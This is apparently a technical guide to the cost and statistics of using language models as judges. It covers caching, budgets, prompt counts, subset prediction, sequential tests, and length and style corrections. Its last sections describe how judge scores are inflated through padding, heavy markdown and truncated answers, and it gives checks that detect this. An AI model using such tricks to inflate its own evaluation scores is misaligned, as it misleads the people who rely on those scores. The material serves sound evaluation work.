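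Prompt caching lowers the cost of judging by less than its advertised discounts suggest. The provider stores the processed opening of a request and charges less when a later request begins with exactly the same text. OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store the text for at least 30 minutes, and a tenth or a twentieth of the normal price to reuse it. But on its recent models the shared text must be at least 1,024 tokens long, and a judge's instructions are often much shorter.

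Lengthening the instructions can then be cheaper than leaving them alone. If K is the minimum length, w and r are the prices of saving and reusing text relative to normal input, and N is the number of requests, lengthening pays when the original shared text is longer than

L = K × (r + (w − r)/N).

For 1,000 requests with r at 0.1, L is about 104 tokens. With GPT-6.2 Sol, where r is 0.05, expanding 300 tokens of instructions to 1,024 would cut the $3.60 cost of 1,000 judgements by about 50 cents. That is a small saving, given that the developer would have to test the changed instructions again. A fast run is also unlikely to get the full saving, because saved text is stored on individual machines, and above 15 requests a minute OpenAI may send some requests to machines that don't have it.

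Caching is more useful when many models are compared with the same anchor. If the anchor's answer always comes first, the requests to judge ten checkpoints on one prompt share about 1,100 tokens, made up of the instructions, the prompt and the anchor's answer. By OpenAI's calculation, the shared text then costs 2.15 times its normal price over ten requests instead of ten times, which halves the total input cost here. Position bias will distort the win rates because the answers are always in the same order. It should affect the ranking of the checkpoints much less, because every checkpoint's answer comes second.

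A local judge has no fee per token, but its hardware costs money. Salinas and colleagues' search cost about $0.45 per 1,000 judgements on rented machines, while Lushtaku and colleagues paid $0.25 per 1,000 for Gemma 4 31B through a hosting service. A GPU (the type of processor that runs these models) rented at $2 an hour would have to make 8,000 judgements an hour to match the hosted price. Local judges therefore save money mainly for developers who already own idle hardware. They also avoid rate limits, but the developer can use only models that fit on the machine.

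Judging each pair of answers in one random order, rather than in both orders, halves the judging cost but makes the win rate somewhat noisier. With a judge as cheap as Haiku 5.5, this saves nine cents per model on 500 prompts, so it is worthwhile only with an expensive judge or a very large number of comparisons.

Shorter verdicts save time as well as money, because a model writes its output one token at a time. In AlpacaEval's table, asking GPT-4 Turbo for an explanation raised its price by 15% and more than doubled its running time, while agreement with people rose by half a point. In the table of current judges, output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, so an explanation of 300 tokens costs almost as much as everything the judge reads.

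Judges that reason can write far more than that. Looram and colleagues counted the tokens two panels of five judges used to decide whether an answer met a single criterion. Each panel read about 5,400 tokens in total, but the large judges wrote 23,000 and the small ones 5,800. The paper gives the times as 496 and 88 milliseconds, but the unit must be seconds, since five models could not write 23,000 tokens in half a second. That makes about 100 seconds per large judge and 18 per small one.

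Judges from 2024 performed just as well without writing an explanation, but a developer should test this again with a current reasoning model. Explanations help a developer find out why a judge prefers one model, but a sample of 50 is usually enough for that.

### Three budgets

The budgets below use the same token counts as the table of current judges. Each judgement takes three seconds, with 32 running in parallel. The developer's own checkpoints run on a GPU that costs $3 an hour, takes two minutes to load a model and then generates a total of 2,000 tokens a second across many answers at once. A developer should replace these assumed speeds with measurements from a short trial.

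The check during training compares one new checkpoint's answers with the stored answers of the previous version, in random order. The choice among ten checkpoints compares each one's answers with the stored answers of the model now in use, then compares the best three with each other, all in both orders. The published comparison covers 20 models from outside companies. Each model costs as much as Sonnet 5.5 and writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning per answer. Two judges from different companies compare each model with a stored anchor in both orders.

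| | Check during training | Ten checkpoints | Published comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 200 | 500 | 750 |
| New answers | 200 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Judge | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol |
| Judgements | 200 | 13,000 | 60,000 |
| Cost of answers | $0.15 | $2.25 | $846 |
| Cost of judging | $0.04 | $2.34 | $216 |
| **Total cost** | **$0.19** | **$4.59** | **$1,062** |
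| Time for answers | 3 minutes | 45 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Time for judging | 19 seconds | 20 minutes | 47 minutes |
| **Total time** | **About 3 minutes** | **65 minutes** | **74 minutes** |

The check during training is cheap enough to run after every checkpoint, and loading the model takes up most of its running time. With only 200 prompts, the margin of error on the win rate is about seven percentage points, so the check can detect a serious fault but not a small improvement.

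A full round-robin of the ten checkpoints would take 45,000 judgements instead of 13,000. With Haiku 5.5 as the judge, this adds only $5.76 and 50 minutes, so saving judgements matters less than it did when judges were expensive. With Sonnet 5.5, it would add $115. Reasoning affects the Haiku budget more than the comparison scheme does. If each checkpoint wrote 5,000 tokens of reasoning per answer, generating the answers would take more than four hours and cost $12.67.

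The times for the published comparison assume that all 20 models run at once, each with 32 answers in progress, and that both judges also run at the same time. Each judge then needs a rate limit of at least 640 requests and 1.1 million input tokens a minute. A few answers that reach the reasoning cap could add about seven minutes. If every provider offered half-price batches, the total cost would fall to $531, but the results might take two days.

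The answers cost $846, four-fifths of this budget, so the developer should keep them. Replacing one of the judges later would then cost only $108.

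## Deciding how many prompts to use

A benchmark with too few prompts can put two models in the wrong order by chance, even if the judge's preferences match people's exactly. Adding prompts reduces this risk slowly, and doesn't correct for a judge whose preferences differ from people's.

### The standard error of a win rate

Suppose a judge would prefer a model's answer on a share p of all the prompts a developer could have used. On one prompt chosen at random, the result is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and its variance is p(1 − p). Averaging n independent results divides the variance by n. The standard error, roughly the typical distance between the measured win rate and p, is the square root of that:

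SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

About 95% of measured win rates fall within 1.96 standard errors of p. Near 50%, this margin is 0.98/√n.

| Prompts | 95% margin, in percentage points | In Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 | ±68 |
| 500 | ±4.4 | ±30 |
| 805 | ±3.5 | ±24 |
| 2,000 | ±2.2 | ±15 |

The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so halving it takes four times as many prompts. According to *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025), judging one model on Arena-Hard's 500 prompts costs $20 with the standard set-up and $2 with GPT-4o as the judge. Going from 500 prompts to 2,000 would add $60 or $6 per model, plus the cost of generating the extra answers. Even with 2,000 prompts, the margin would be large compared with the differences between leading models, since Arena's top 50 span only 55 Elo points. A margin of ±5 points would take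 about 18,500 prompts.

The formula assumes that every result is a win or a loss. Scores that include ties or partial credit vary less, so the formula overstates their error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the variance from the scores and dividing it by n. If a fifth of the results are ties worth half a win, the margin for 500 prompts falls from ±4.4 to ±3.9 points.

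A more serious mistake is to treat related results as independent. A judge that sees 500 pairs of answers in both orders makes 1,000 judgements, but they cover only 500 prompts. Miller found that on MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, the correct standard error was 1.9 times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, it was three times the one calculated that way. Arena-Hard v0.1 has two prompts from each of its 250 topics. If the results on the two prompts in a topic had a correlation of 0.2, the standard error would be about 10% larger than the formula gives. When the groups are equal in size, the remedy is to average the results within each group and calculate the standard error from those averages.

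### Comparing two models on the same prompts

A developer usually wants to know the difference between two models, not the exact win rate of either. If both models answer the same prompts and face the same anchor, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B),

where r is the correlation between the two models' results across prompts. It is usually positive, because some prompts are hard for most models, and a poor answer from the anchor helps both models at once.

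Suppose two models each win about half of 500 prompts. The margin of error on the difference between their win rates would be ±6.2 points if they answered different prompts, but ±4.4 if they answered the same prompts and their results had a correlation of 0.5. Using the same prompts therefore halves the variance, as doubling the number of prompts would, at no extra cost. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of a third at this correlation, but the formula gives a half.) The calculation needs each model's result on every prompt, so the developer should save those as well as the final win rates.

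### How many prompts a small difference takes

Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a sign test to calculate how many prompts an anchor-based benchmark needs to detect a given difference between two models. The test ignores prompts on which both models get the same verdict against the anchor, and checks whether one model gets the better verdict on the remaining, informative prompts more often than chance would explain.

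The researchers allowed a 5% chance of declaring a model better when it isn't. They also required a power of 80%, meaning that the test detects a real difference four times out of five. If the better model gets the better verdict on a share p of informative prompts, the standard formula for the number required is

N = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]².

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal-curve values for a one-sided 5% significance level and 80% power. Detecting an edge of 55% to 45% takes 617 informative comparisons. The total number of prompts needed is N, the number of informative comparisons, divided by the share of prompts that are informative. That share was 61% with the best anchor, o3 Mini, and 45% with the worst, o3.

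| Better model's share of informative prompts | Informative comparisons | Prompts with o3 Mini as anchor | Prompts with o3 as anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 70% | 37 | 61 | 83 |

Arena-Hard v2.0 has 750 prompts, too few to reliably detect a 55% edge with either anchor. By the same formula, it would detect that edge about 69% of the time with o3 Mini as the anchor and 58% of the time with o3. These estimates may be optimistic because they use each anchor's average over all pairs of models, and closely matched models may get the same verdict more often than the average pair.

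The test is also one-sided, which suits a developer who only wants to know whether a new version is better than the old one. Finding out which of two unfamiliar models is better takes a two-sided test and about 783 informative comparisons.

A test that uses the size of each win needs fewer prompts. With five-level verdicts, two models' results against the anchor may differ by a single step or by several, as when one clearly wins and the other clearly loses. The sign test counts these differences equally, while the Wilcoxon signed-rank test gives more weight to larger ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues simulated the Wilcoxon test by drawing repeatedly from their real verdicts. It needed 930 prompts to detect a 55% edge at an average level of informativeness, compared with 1,143 for the sign test. But this 19% reduction requires five-level verdicts, which Gao and colleagues found usually made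 a judge's ranking less like Arena's.

Comparing two models directly wastes fewer prompts. In Han and Kim's study, Claude Opus 5.5 gave contradictory verdicts on only 10.6% of pairs. At that rate, about 690 prompts would leave the 617 decisive verdicts needed to detect a 55% win rate.

### More prompts or more judgements per prompt

Gao and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of judgements, using many prompts once each is better than using fewer prompts several times each. When they compared more pairs of models on fewer prompts, keeping the number of judgements the same, both the average agreement with Arena and the lower end of its 95% interval fell.

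The same holds for repeating a judgement. The variance of a win rate has two parts. One, V, comes from differences between prompts, and the other, S, from randomness in the results on a given prompt. With K results on each of n prompts, the variance is

(V + S/K)/n.

If the total number of results, B = nK, is fixed, the variance equals (KV + S)/B, which is smallest when K is 1. In an example from Miller, where V is 1/12 and S is 1/6, generating and scoring a second answer to every prompt cuts the variance by a third, while doubling the number of prompts cuts it by half. Adding more answers to the same prompts can't cut the variance in this example by more than two-thirds.

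Repeats make more sense when answers cost far more than judgements. If an answer costs c_a and a judgement costs c_j, and S now covers only the judge's randomness, the best number of judgements per answer is

K = √((S/V) × (c_a/c_j)).

For example, an answer with 5,000 tokens of reasoning costs about 5.6 cents at Claude Sonnet 5.5's prices, and a judgement by Haiku 5.5 costs 0.018 cents. If S is a tenth of V, the best number of judgements per answer is about six. But for the same total spending, the variance would be only 6% lower than with one judgement, so adding prompts is still the main way to gain precision.

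Miller advises against setting the evaluated model's temperature to zero to remove randomness, because this changes the behaviour under test and may not reduce the error. In Miller's example of a true-or-false test, it raises V from 1/12 to 1/4. That equals the total variance of a single answer at the normal temperature, so the error is no smaller, and the developer can no longer reduce it by repeating answers.

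Using a cheaper judge also leaves money for more prompts. Gao and colleagues estimated that Llama 3.1 70B costs $0.05 per million tokens, counting only electricity, compared with $5 for GPT-4 Turbo. They then looked for the best combination at each budget and found that open-weight judges had a clear advantage at the smallest budgets.

### Testing on a representative subset

Many prompts in a benchmark give nearly the same information, so a well-chosen subset might predict the full result. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, reduced several benchmarks to 100 prompts or questions per test, including AlpacaEval 2.0. Their method relies on item response theory, which designers of school exams use to estimate both the ability of students and the difficulty of questions:

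1. Collect the results of models that have already completed the full benchmark.
2. Fit a model in which the chance of success on prompt i is 1 / (1 + e^(−αᵢ·θ + βᵢ)). Here θ describes the evaluated model's abilities, αᵢ the abilities the prompt requires, and βᵢ its difficulty.
3. Group prompts with similar values of α and β, and choose the most typical prompt from each group.
4. Run a new model on the chosen prompts, weighting each by the size of its group.
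5. Use those results to estimate θ and predict the results on the other prompts, then combine the prediction with the weighted average.

On AlpacaEval, scores on 100 carefully selected prompts predicted a model's score on all 805 with an average error of about two percentage points. Using only those 100 reduces the cost of judging a model from about $10 to $1.24. Random selection needed 200 prompts to do equally well, so careful selection saved about $1.24 per model.

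Two points is still a large error when models have similar scores. GPT-4 and Mistral Large, for example, were 2.2 points apart on AlpacaEval. The error is also measured against the full benchmark's score, which has its own sampling error.

The method remained about as accurate when Maia Polo and colleagues fitted it to older models and tested it on newer ones, even when the test covered the latest six months of AlpacaEval entries. But they warned that its predictions could get worse if models improve rapidly or if a model fails easy tasks while succeeding at hard ones. They recommended periodically choosing the prompts again using results from newer models.

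Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested that weakness. They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks with answer keys, using results from at least 84 models on each. In one test, the methods predicted the scores of a held-out random quarter of the models. In the other, they used results from the weakest half of the models to predict the scores of the strongest 30%. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

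| Method | Questions | New models similar to old ones | New models stronger than old ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 50 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Average of a random sample | 100 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| *tinyBenchmarks*' method | 50 | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Random sample with regression | 50 | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Corrected prediction (AIPW) | 50 | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Regression learns how results on the sampled questions relate to the full score. It was among the best methods for similar models, but nearly three times worse than a simple average for stronger ones because the relationship it had learned no longer held. The method from *tinyBenchmarks* also lost its advantage for stronger models, but at this size it was little worse than random sampling. With 200 questions, its error for stronger models was 16.5% larger than random sampling's.

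The last method in the table, augmented inverse propensity weighting, is safer because it checks its own predictions. It uses the old models' results to predict the new model's result on every question. With n sampled questions out of N, the estimate is

sample average + (1 − n/N) × (average prediction for the other questions − average prediction for the sample).

Suppose a model gets 60% of its sampled questions right, and the predictions average 58% for the sample and 62% for the very large set of remaining questions. The sample was slightly harder than the rest, so the estimate rises to 64%. If the predictions are useless, the correction tends towards zero and the estimate is roughly the ordinary average. The gains are modest for stronger models, at 12.6% with 50 questions and 2.3% with 200.

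Zhang and colleagues write that no method beats a random sample twice as large. Their averages support this for models stronger than the earlier ones, but not for similar models, where regression on 50 questions had a smaller error than the average of 100. Regression is therefore likely to work better for a series of checkpoints from one training run than for a new model that outperforms everything before it. None of the 19 benchmarks measures preference, but predicting preference with these methods would also depend on old results, and a new judge or anchor would make those results out of date.

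Tests on audio models in *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) support the same conclusion. They used 12 models to choose the items and six others to check the result. Scores on 200 random items had a correlation of 0.96 with the full scores. The average correlation over subsets of 10 to 200 items was 0.89 for both random selection and methods that use item response theory, and 0.85 for regression.

Newer methods are designed to select questions without relying on earlier models' mistakes. *Scales++* (2025) selects them by the mental skills they demand, and *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026) uses only the meaning of the text. Using 0.25% of the questions on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of tests with answer keys, *Scales++* predicted full scores with an average error of 3.2%. That error is small enough to estimate roughly how well a model performs, but too large to distinguish between two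 versions of it.

### Adaptive comparisons and early stopping

Fixing the number of prompts in advance wastes judgements when one model is clearly better. By the power calculation above, detecting a 70% win rate takes 37 informative comparisons, while detecting a 55% win rate takes 617. A developer who doesn't know the size of the difference can start with a few prompts and continue only if the result is still unclear.

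Simply stopping at the first significant result is a mistake, because every check is another chance for a false alarm. Checking an ordinary two-sided test at five evenly spaced points raises the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 14%. A sequential test avoids this. One version, for comparing a new model directly with an old one, works like a series of bets:

1. Put the prompts in random order and start with a score of 1.
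2. Multiply the score by 1.1 when the new model wins and by 0.9 when it loses. Leave it unchanged after a tie.
3. Stop and accept the new model as better if the score reaches 20.
4. Stop and give up if the score falls to 0.21.

If the models are equally good, wins and losses are equally likely, so the average multiplier is 1. A score that starts at 1 and doesn't rise on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often the developer checks. Statisticians call such a score an e-process. The multipliers 1.1 and 0.9 suit an expected win rate of 55%.

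This test has about the same power (80%) as the fixed test with 617 comparisons. It stops after about 430 comparisons on average if the new model's true win rate is 55%, about 290 if the models are equal and about 200 if the true win rate is 60%. Some runs take more than 617 comparisons, so the developer still needs enough prompts for a longer run or a limit on the number of comparisons. If a run stops early because the new model is ahead, its win rate tends to be too high, so a published win rate should come from a full run.

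Early stopping saves little if the developer has already generated all the answers and judging is cheap. Generating and judging answers to 100 prompts at a time saves on both steps, but each round has to wait for the previous one, so the method suits batch processing poorly.

With more than two models, the software can also choose which ones to compare next. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) describes a method that combines e-processes with active selection of both models and prompts, guided by a language model. It is unclear how mistakes in that guidance affect the cost. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) addresses the narrower task of finding the best model when some comparisons cost more than others. A developer who needs only a winner can stop testing the weaker candidates early.

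Evidence for adaptive methods often comes from replaying old data. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026), for example, simulates an adaptive method on comparisons that others had already collected. A replay can't include comparisons that nobody made, so the savings may differ in live use. If a developer chooses prompts because they separate the models, the win rate also no longer describes the original mixture of prompts unless the developer reweights the results.

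### Errors that more prompts do not reduce

All these margins and tests concern sampling error, the difference between the judge's verdicts on the chosen prompts and its verdicts on all prompts of the same kind. Bias is the difference between the judge's preferences and people's, and it stays the same however many prompts the benchmark has. If the judge's long-run win rate differs from the human one by b, the typical error is

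√(b² + p(1 − p)/n).

Suppose people prefer model A to model B on 52% of prompts, but the judge prefers A on only 48%.

| Prompts | Typical sampling error, in points | Typical total error, in points | Chance that the benchmark ranks A first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 34% |
| 500 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 19% |
| 2,000 | 1.1 | 4.2 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 4.0 | Below 0.1% |

The estimate of A's win rate improves slightly as the benchmark grows, but the ranking becomes more reliably wrong.

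Don-Yehiya and colleagues observed a similar limit in real data. They repeatedly drew between 50 and 750 prompts from Arena-Hard v2.0, had DeepSeek-V3 judge every pair of models, and compared the resulting rankings with Arena's. Agreement varied less between draws when the samples were larger, but the average tau hardly rose and was only 0.495 with all 750 prompts.

The mixture of prompts, as well as the judge, can limit agreement with human rankings. Developers who have a human ranking can check for this limit by ranking their models on random subsets of, say, 100, 200 and 400 prompts. If agreement with the human ranking is still rising at 400, more prompts will probably help. If the models' rankings are stable and agreement has stopped rising, the money is better spent on a different judge, a different mixture of prompts or human labels.

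## Correcting for length, formatting and deliberate score-raising

Judges tend to prefer long, heavily formatted answers, and adding prompts doesn't reduce this bias. The bias also lets developers raise a score without improving the model. Dubois and colleagues used AlpacaEval to compare GPT-4 Turbo with and without instructions about length. Against the same model with neither instruction, its win rate was 64.3% when they told it to answer "with as much detail as possible" and 22.9% when they told it to be as concise as it could without leaving out necessary information.

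AlpacaEval's developers knew from the start that it favored longer answers, but they didn't correct for this because the human annotators in their data had a similar bias. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, models that gave long answers began to rise in the rankings. In March 2024, Snorkel's fine-tuned Mistral model had a win rate of 34.9%, ahead of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4. Its answers averaged 2,616 characters, nearly twice as long as those of the other two.

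### How length-controlled AlpacaEval works

Length control estimates what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the anchor's. It uses logistic regression, a statistical method for predicting the probability of one of two outcomes. For model m, anchor b and instruction x, the predicted probability that the judge prefers the model is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(Q + L + D))).

The exponent has three terms:

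- **Model:** Q = θ_m − θ_b, the difference in general quality.
- **Length:** L = φ_m × tanh((length of m's answer − length of b's answer) / s), where s is the standard deviation of the length differences and φ_m is the strength of the length effect for this model.
- **Instruction:** D = (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x, where γ_x is the difficulty of the instruction for the anchor and the ψ values allow difficulty to affect the two models differently.

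The tanh function levels off, so each further increase in length matters less. A length difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76, a difference of two counts as 0.96, and no difference counts as more than 1.

The calculation has four steps:

1. Fit a regression to all models on the leaderboard to estimate the difficulty of each instruction.
2. Keep those difficulties fixed and fit the remaining terms for each model separately, so that a new entry doesn't change the old scores.
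3. Set the length term to zero and calculate P for every instruction.
4. Average the results over the 805 instructions.

Suppose a model is exactly as good as the anchor, φ is 0.8 and every answer is one standard deviation longer than the anchor's. The length term is 0.8 × 0.76, or 0.61, which gives a win rate of 65%. Setting the term to zero returns the win rate to 50%.

The correction needs no new judgements, but the existing data must be varied. If a model's answers were always longer than the anchor's by the same amount, the regression couldn't separate the effects of length and quality. Estimating the difficulty of each instruction also requires results from many models. With 120 models, the regression estimates about 1,165 parameters from 96,600 verdicts. A developer with two models and a new prompt set has far less data and may do better without the instruction term, which mainly adds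 precision.

The table shows win rates for the concise and detailed versions of six models. The last two columns convert the gap between the versions to Elo points.

| Model | Uncorrected | Length-controlled | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.9% to 51.6% | 313 | 68 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 18.2% to 30.3% | 201 | 116 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% to 23.2% | 21.6% to 33.8% | 186 | 107 |
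| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% to 24.6% | 23.0% to 23.2% | 125 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% to 12.8% | 15.8% to 22.0% | 106 | 71 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0% to 2.9% | 4.5% to 6.8% | 66 | 76 |

Length control almost eliminated the gap for Mixtral, but only roughly halved it for Claude 2.1 and slightly widened it for Alpaca. GPT-4 Turbo still has a gap of 68 points, more than the 55 points between the first and fiftieth models on Arena. Part of the remaining gap may reflect a real difference in quality, since a concise answer can leave out something useful.

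With length control, GPT-4's June 2023 version, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters, rose 20 places in the ranking, while Snorkel's model fell eight. The evidence that length control makes scores harder to manipulate is stronger than the evidence that it improves agreement with people, because the gain in correlation with Arena had a bootstrap p-value of 0.07.

### Regularisation against truncated answers

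Length control introduces a new weakness. If a model's bad answers are all very short, the regression can attribute the losses to length and remove their effect from the score. Dubois and colleagues tested this by cutting most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters. The uncorrected win rate was appropriately low, at 3.7%, but simple length control raised it to 25.9%.

They therefore added regularisation, a penalty on large values of φ. With this penalty, the regression attributes losses to the model's quality first, and to length only when quality can't fully explain them. The score of the truncated answers fell to 12.2%, and ordinary models' scores barely changed. The protection is incomplete, since 12.2% is still more than three times the uncorrected figure.

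The researchers also compared length control with two simpler methods. Length balancing calculates separate win rates for prompts where the model's answer is longer and prompts where it is shorter, and averages the two. Length normalisation divides the win rate by a function of the average difference in length.

| Method | Rho with Arena | Variation in win rate between concise, normal and detailed versions | Points gained by truncation |
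|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.94 | 26% | 0 |
| Length control | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length normalisation | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length balancing | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

Length balancing is easy to exploit because a handful of prompts can make up half the score. Length normalisation resists truncation better than length control does, but its result is no longer a true win rate. For example, two models' scores against each other need not add up to 100%.

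### Style control on Arena and Arena-Hard

Arena applies a similar correction to human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced it in August 2024 with four features: answer length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The last three come from markdown, the simple code that chat models use for formatting. Style control adds the features to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a − Σγₖzₖ)).

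Here a and b are the models' strengths with style removed, and γₖ is the effect of feature k. The value zₖ is a rescaled version of (A's amount − B's amount) / (A's amount + B's amount). Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative to the total, so answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 before rescaling, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33.

Length had the largest effect, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If these effects are per standard deviation, as is usual, a one-standard-deviation increase in length added about 43 Elo points, and the same increase in lists, headers or bold text added 3 to 5. When LMSYS left length out, the effect of lists more than tripled, because longer answers tend to contain more lists.

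Controlling for all four features moved Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Unlike length-controlled AlpacaEval, style control estimates one length effect for all models, so it treats a model that writes unusually well at length like one that pads its answers.

Voters also respond to features beyond these four, so in April 2025 Arena added controls for the number of emojis and the tone of the answer, as classified by Gemini 2.0 Flash. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. With these controls, Grok-3 and the customised version of Llama 4 fell, and Claude 3.7 rose. In August 2025, Arena went back to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model for its search leaderboard after finding that style affected votes differently there.

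Arena-Hard applies the same method to a judge's verdicts, except that it measures the density of formatting in each answer. To test this, Li and colleagues gave three models extra style instructions and had GPT-4 Turbo judge the answers. Each cell shows the score without style control, then with it.

| Instruction | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 → 41.7 | 78.6 → 75.5 | 23.1 → 33.2 |
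| Explain in as much detail as possible | 53.5 → 39.8 | 80.0 → 71.2 | 25.6 → 28.9 |
| Use as much markdown as possible | 44.9 → 34.9 | 74.5 → 69.3 | 22.0 → 27.9 |
| Never use markdown | 37.5 → 39.9 | 61.7 → 62.5 | 18.0 → 30.4 |
| Be chatty | 44.3 → 39.5 | 68.2 → 61.5 | 17.1 → 27.3 |

Without style control, asking for detail raised all three models' scores, Llama's by nine points. With style control, each model scored lower when asked for detail than with no extra instruction. Li and colleagues conclude that developers can't raise style-controlled scores by manipulating length or markdown, although they tried only four instructions.

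Style control may also overcorrect. Asking Llama for more markdown barely changed its original score but lowered its controlled score by almost seven points. Perhaps the formatting really was excessive, or perhaps the correction subtracted more than the judge had added. Li and colleagues collected no human votes on these answers, so the test can't show which explanation is right. Style control also doesn't remove every effect of such instructions. Gemini lost 13 points when told never to use markdown, even after the correction.

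### Whether a correction removes real preferences

The main objection to these corrections is that people like detail and formatting too. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard based on votes from users of the company's chat application. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the alternative won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Users also preferred richer formatting. Removing these effects can therefore worsen a developer's prediction of which model people will choose.

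But such figures don't show that length itself caused the votes. A longer answer may win because it explains its reasoning or covers more of the question, and LMSYS warns that its regression can't separate these causes. In Scale AI's data, for example, users preferred answers that took longer to load. Its researchers suggest that people may associate a wait with careful thought, but accept that the regression may have missed another cause. Randomly assigning length and formatting to answers of equal content would be a better test.

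Those who favour correction reply that judges like length and formatting more than people do. If so, the ideal correction would remove only the excess. Suppose one standard deviation of extra length adds 0.25 to the log-odds that people choose an answer and 0.60 to the log-odds that the judge does. Between two answers that differ only by that much length, people choose the longer one 56% of the time and the judge 65%. Setting the judge's length term to zero lowers its rate to 50%, so it goes from nine points above the human rate to six points below. In general, removing the whole effect brings the judge closer to people only if the judge's preference is more than twice as strong as theirs.

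Length-controlled AlpacaEval's higher correlation with Arena's rankings is consistent with such a strong bias, because Arena did not yet have style control when Dubois and colleagues compared the two. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, April 2026) directly compared people and judges on formatting by showing them 30 pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown and one in plain prose.

| Annotator | Chose markdown |
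|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% |
| Two people, average | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 53% |

Four of the five judges chose markdown more often than the human annotators did. However, only two people annotated the pairs, and one was Soumik, who knew what the study was testing. They chose markdown 63% and 50% of the time and agreed on only 53% of pairs. The margin of error on their average is about 13 points, so the result is fairly convincing for the Gemini models but not for Llama. The judges are also old by now, since Soumik ran the experiments between April and June 2025.

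The judges' preference for markdown depended on the subject. On a larger set of 50 pairs, each shown in both orders, Claude Sonnet 4 always chose markdown for mathematics and factual questions but had no overall preference in creative writing. Headers and lists may make a technical answer easier to read, so some of the preference could be reasonable. The human results don't show whether people's preference also varies by subject.

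Judges also differ in how strongly they favour longer answers. Soumik tested five judges on pairs in which one answer was mostly a padded version of the other. Llama 3.3 70B chose the longer answer more often than the shorter one by 44 percentage points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so by 40. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the shorter answer by 4 and 12 points, but with 50 pairs these differences could be due to chance. A length correction estimated for one judge may therefore be wrong for another. When the shorter answer was incomplete, all five judges chose the complete one at least 88% of the time.

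Changing the judge's instructions is an alternative to correcting the scores, but it can replace one bias with another. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced Claude Sonnet 4's margin in favour of markdown from 68 points to 49. It also changed GPT-4o's slight preference for shorter answers into a 26-point preference for longer ones.

A benchmark needs to control for style if the human ranking it is compared with does. A developer who wants to predict users' choices, including the influence of style, should compare the scores with and without style control against uncorrected votes and keep whichever agrees better. Publishing both scores also lets readers see how much of a model's lead comes from style.

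### Checks for inflated scores

Automatic judges have given high scores to answers without useful content, so a high win rate alone doesn't prove that a model is good. Most checks are cheap if the developer has saved the answers. The costs below are for judging answers to 500 prompts in both orders with Claude Haiku 5.5, unless the table lists another judge or number of prompts.

| Check | Warning sign | Judging cost |
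|---|---|---|
| Calculate the score with and without style control | The score changes much more than other models' scores do | None |
| Compare answer lengths and formatting with those of other models | Many answers are extremely short, long or repetitive | None |
| Ask the model for concise and for detailed answers | The detailed version scores much higher | $0.36 |
| Use a judge from another company | The model's lead disappears | $3.60 with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol |
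| Use new prompts selected in the same way | The model falls and others don't | $0.18 |
| Give the judge answers to the wrong prompts | The judge prefers some of them to the anchor's answers | About $0.02 for 50 prompts |

If a model's score falls sharply under style control, much of the score came from length or formatting. A sharp rise may mean that the correction is inflating the scores of bad answers. In Dubois and colleagues' truncation test, length control raised the score by the equivalent of 223 Elo points, even with regularisation. The largest rise among the ordinary models they list was about 150. Neither change proves that a developer was trying to raise the score, because some models are naturally brief or wordy.

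A developer can test the judge itself by giving it 50 answers that are fluent and well formatted but respond to the wrong prompts. The judge should reject almost all of them. If it rejects all 50, its true error rate is probably below 6%. If it accepts several, the developer should fix the judge's instructions or replace the judge before trusting any score.

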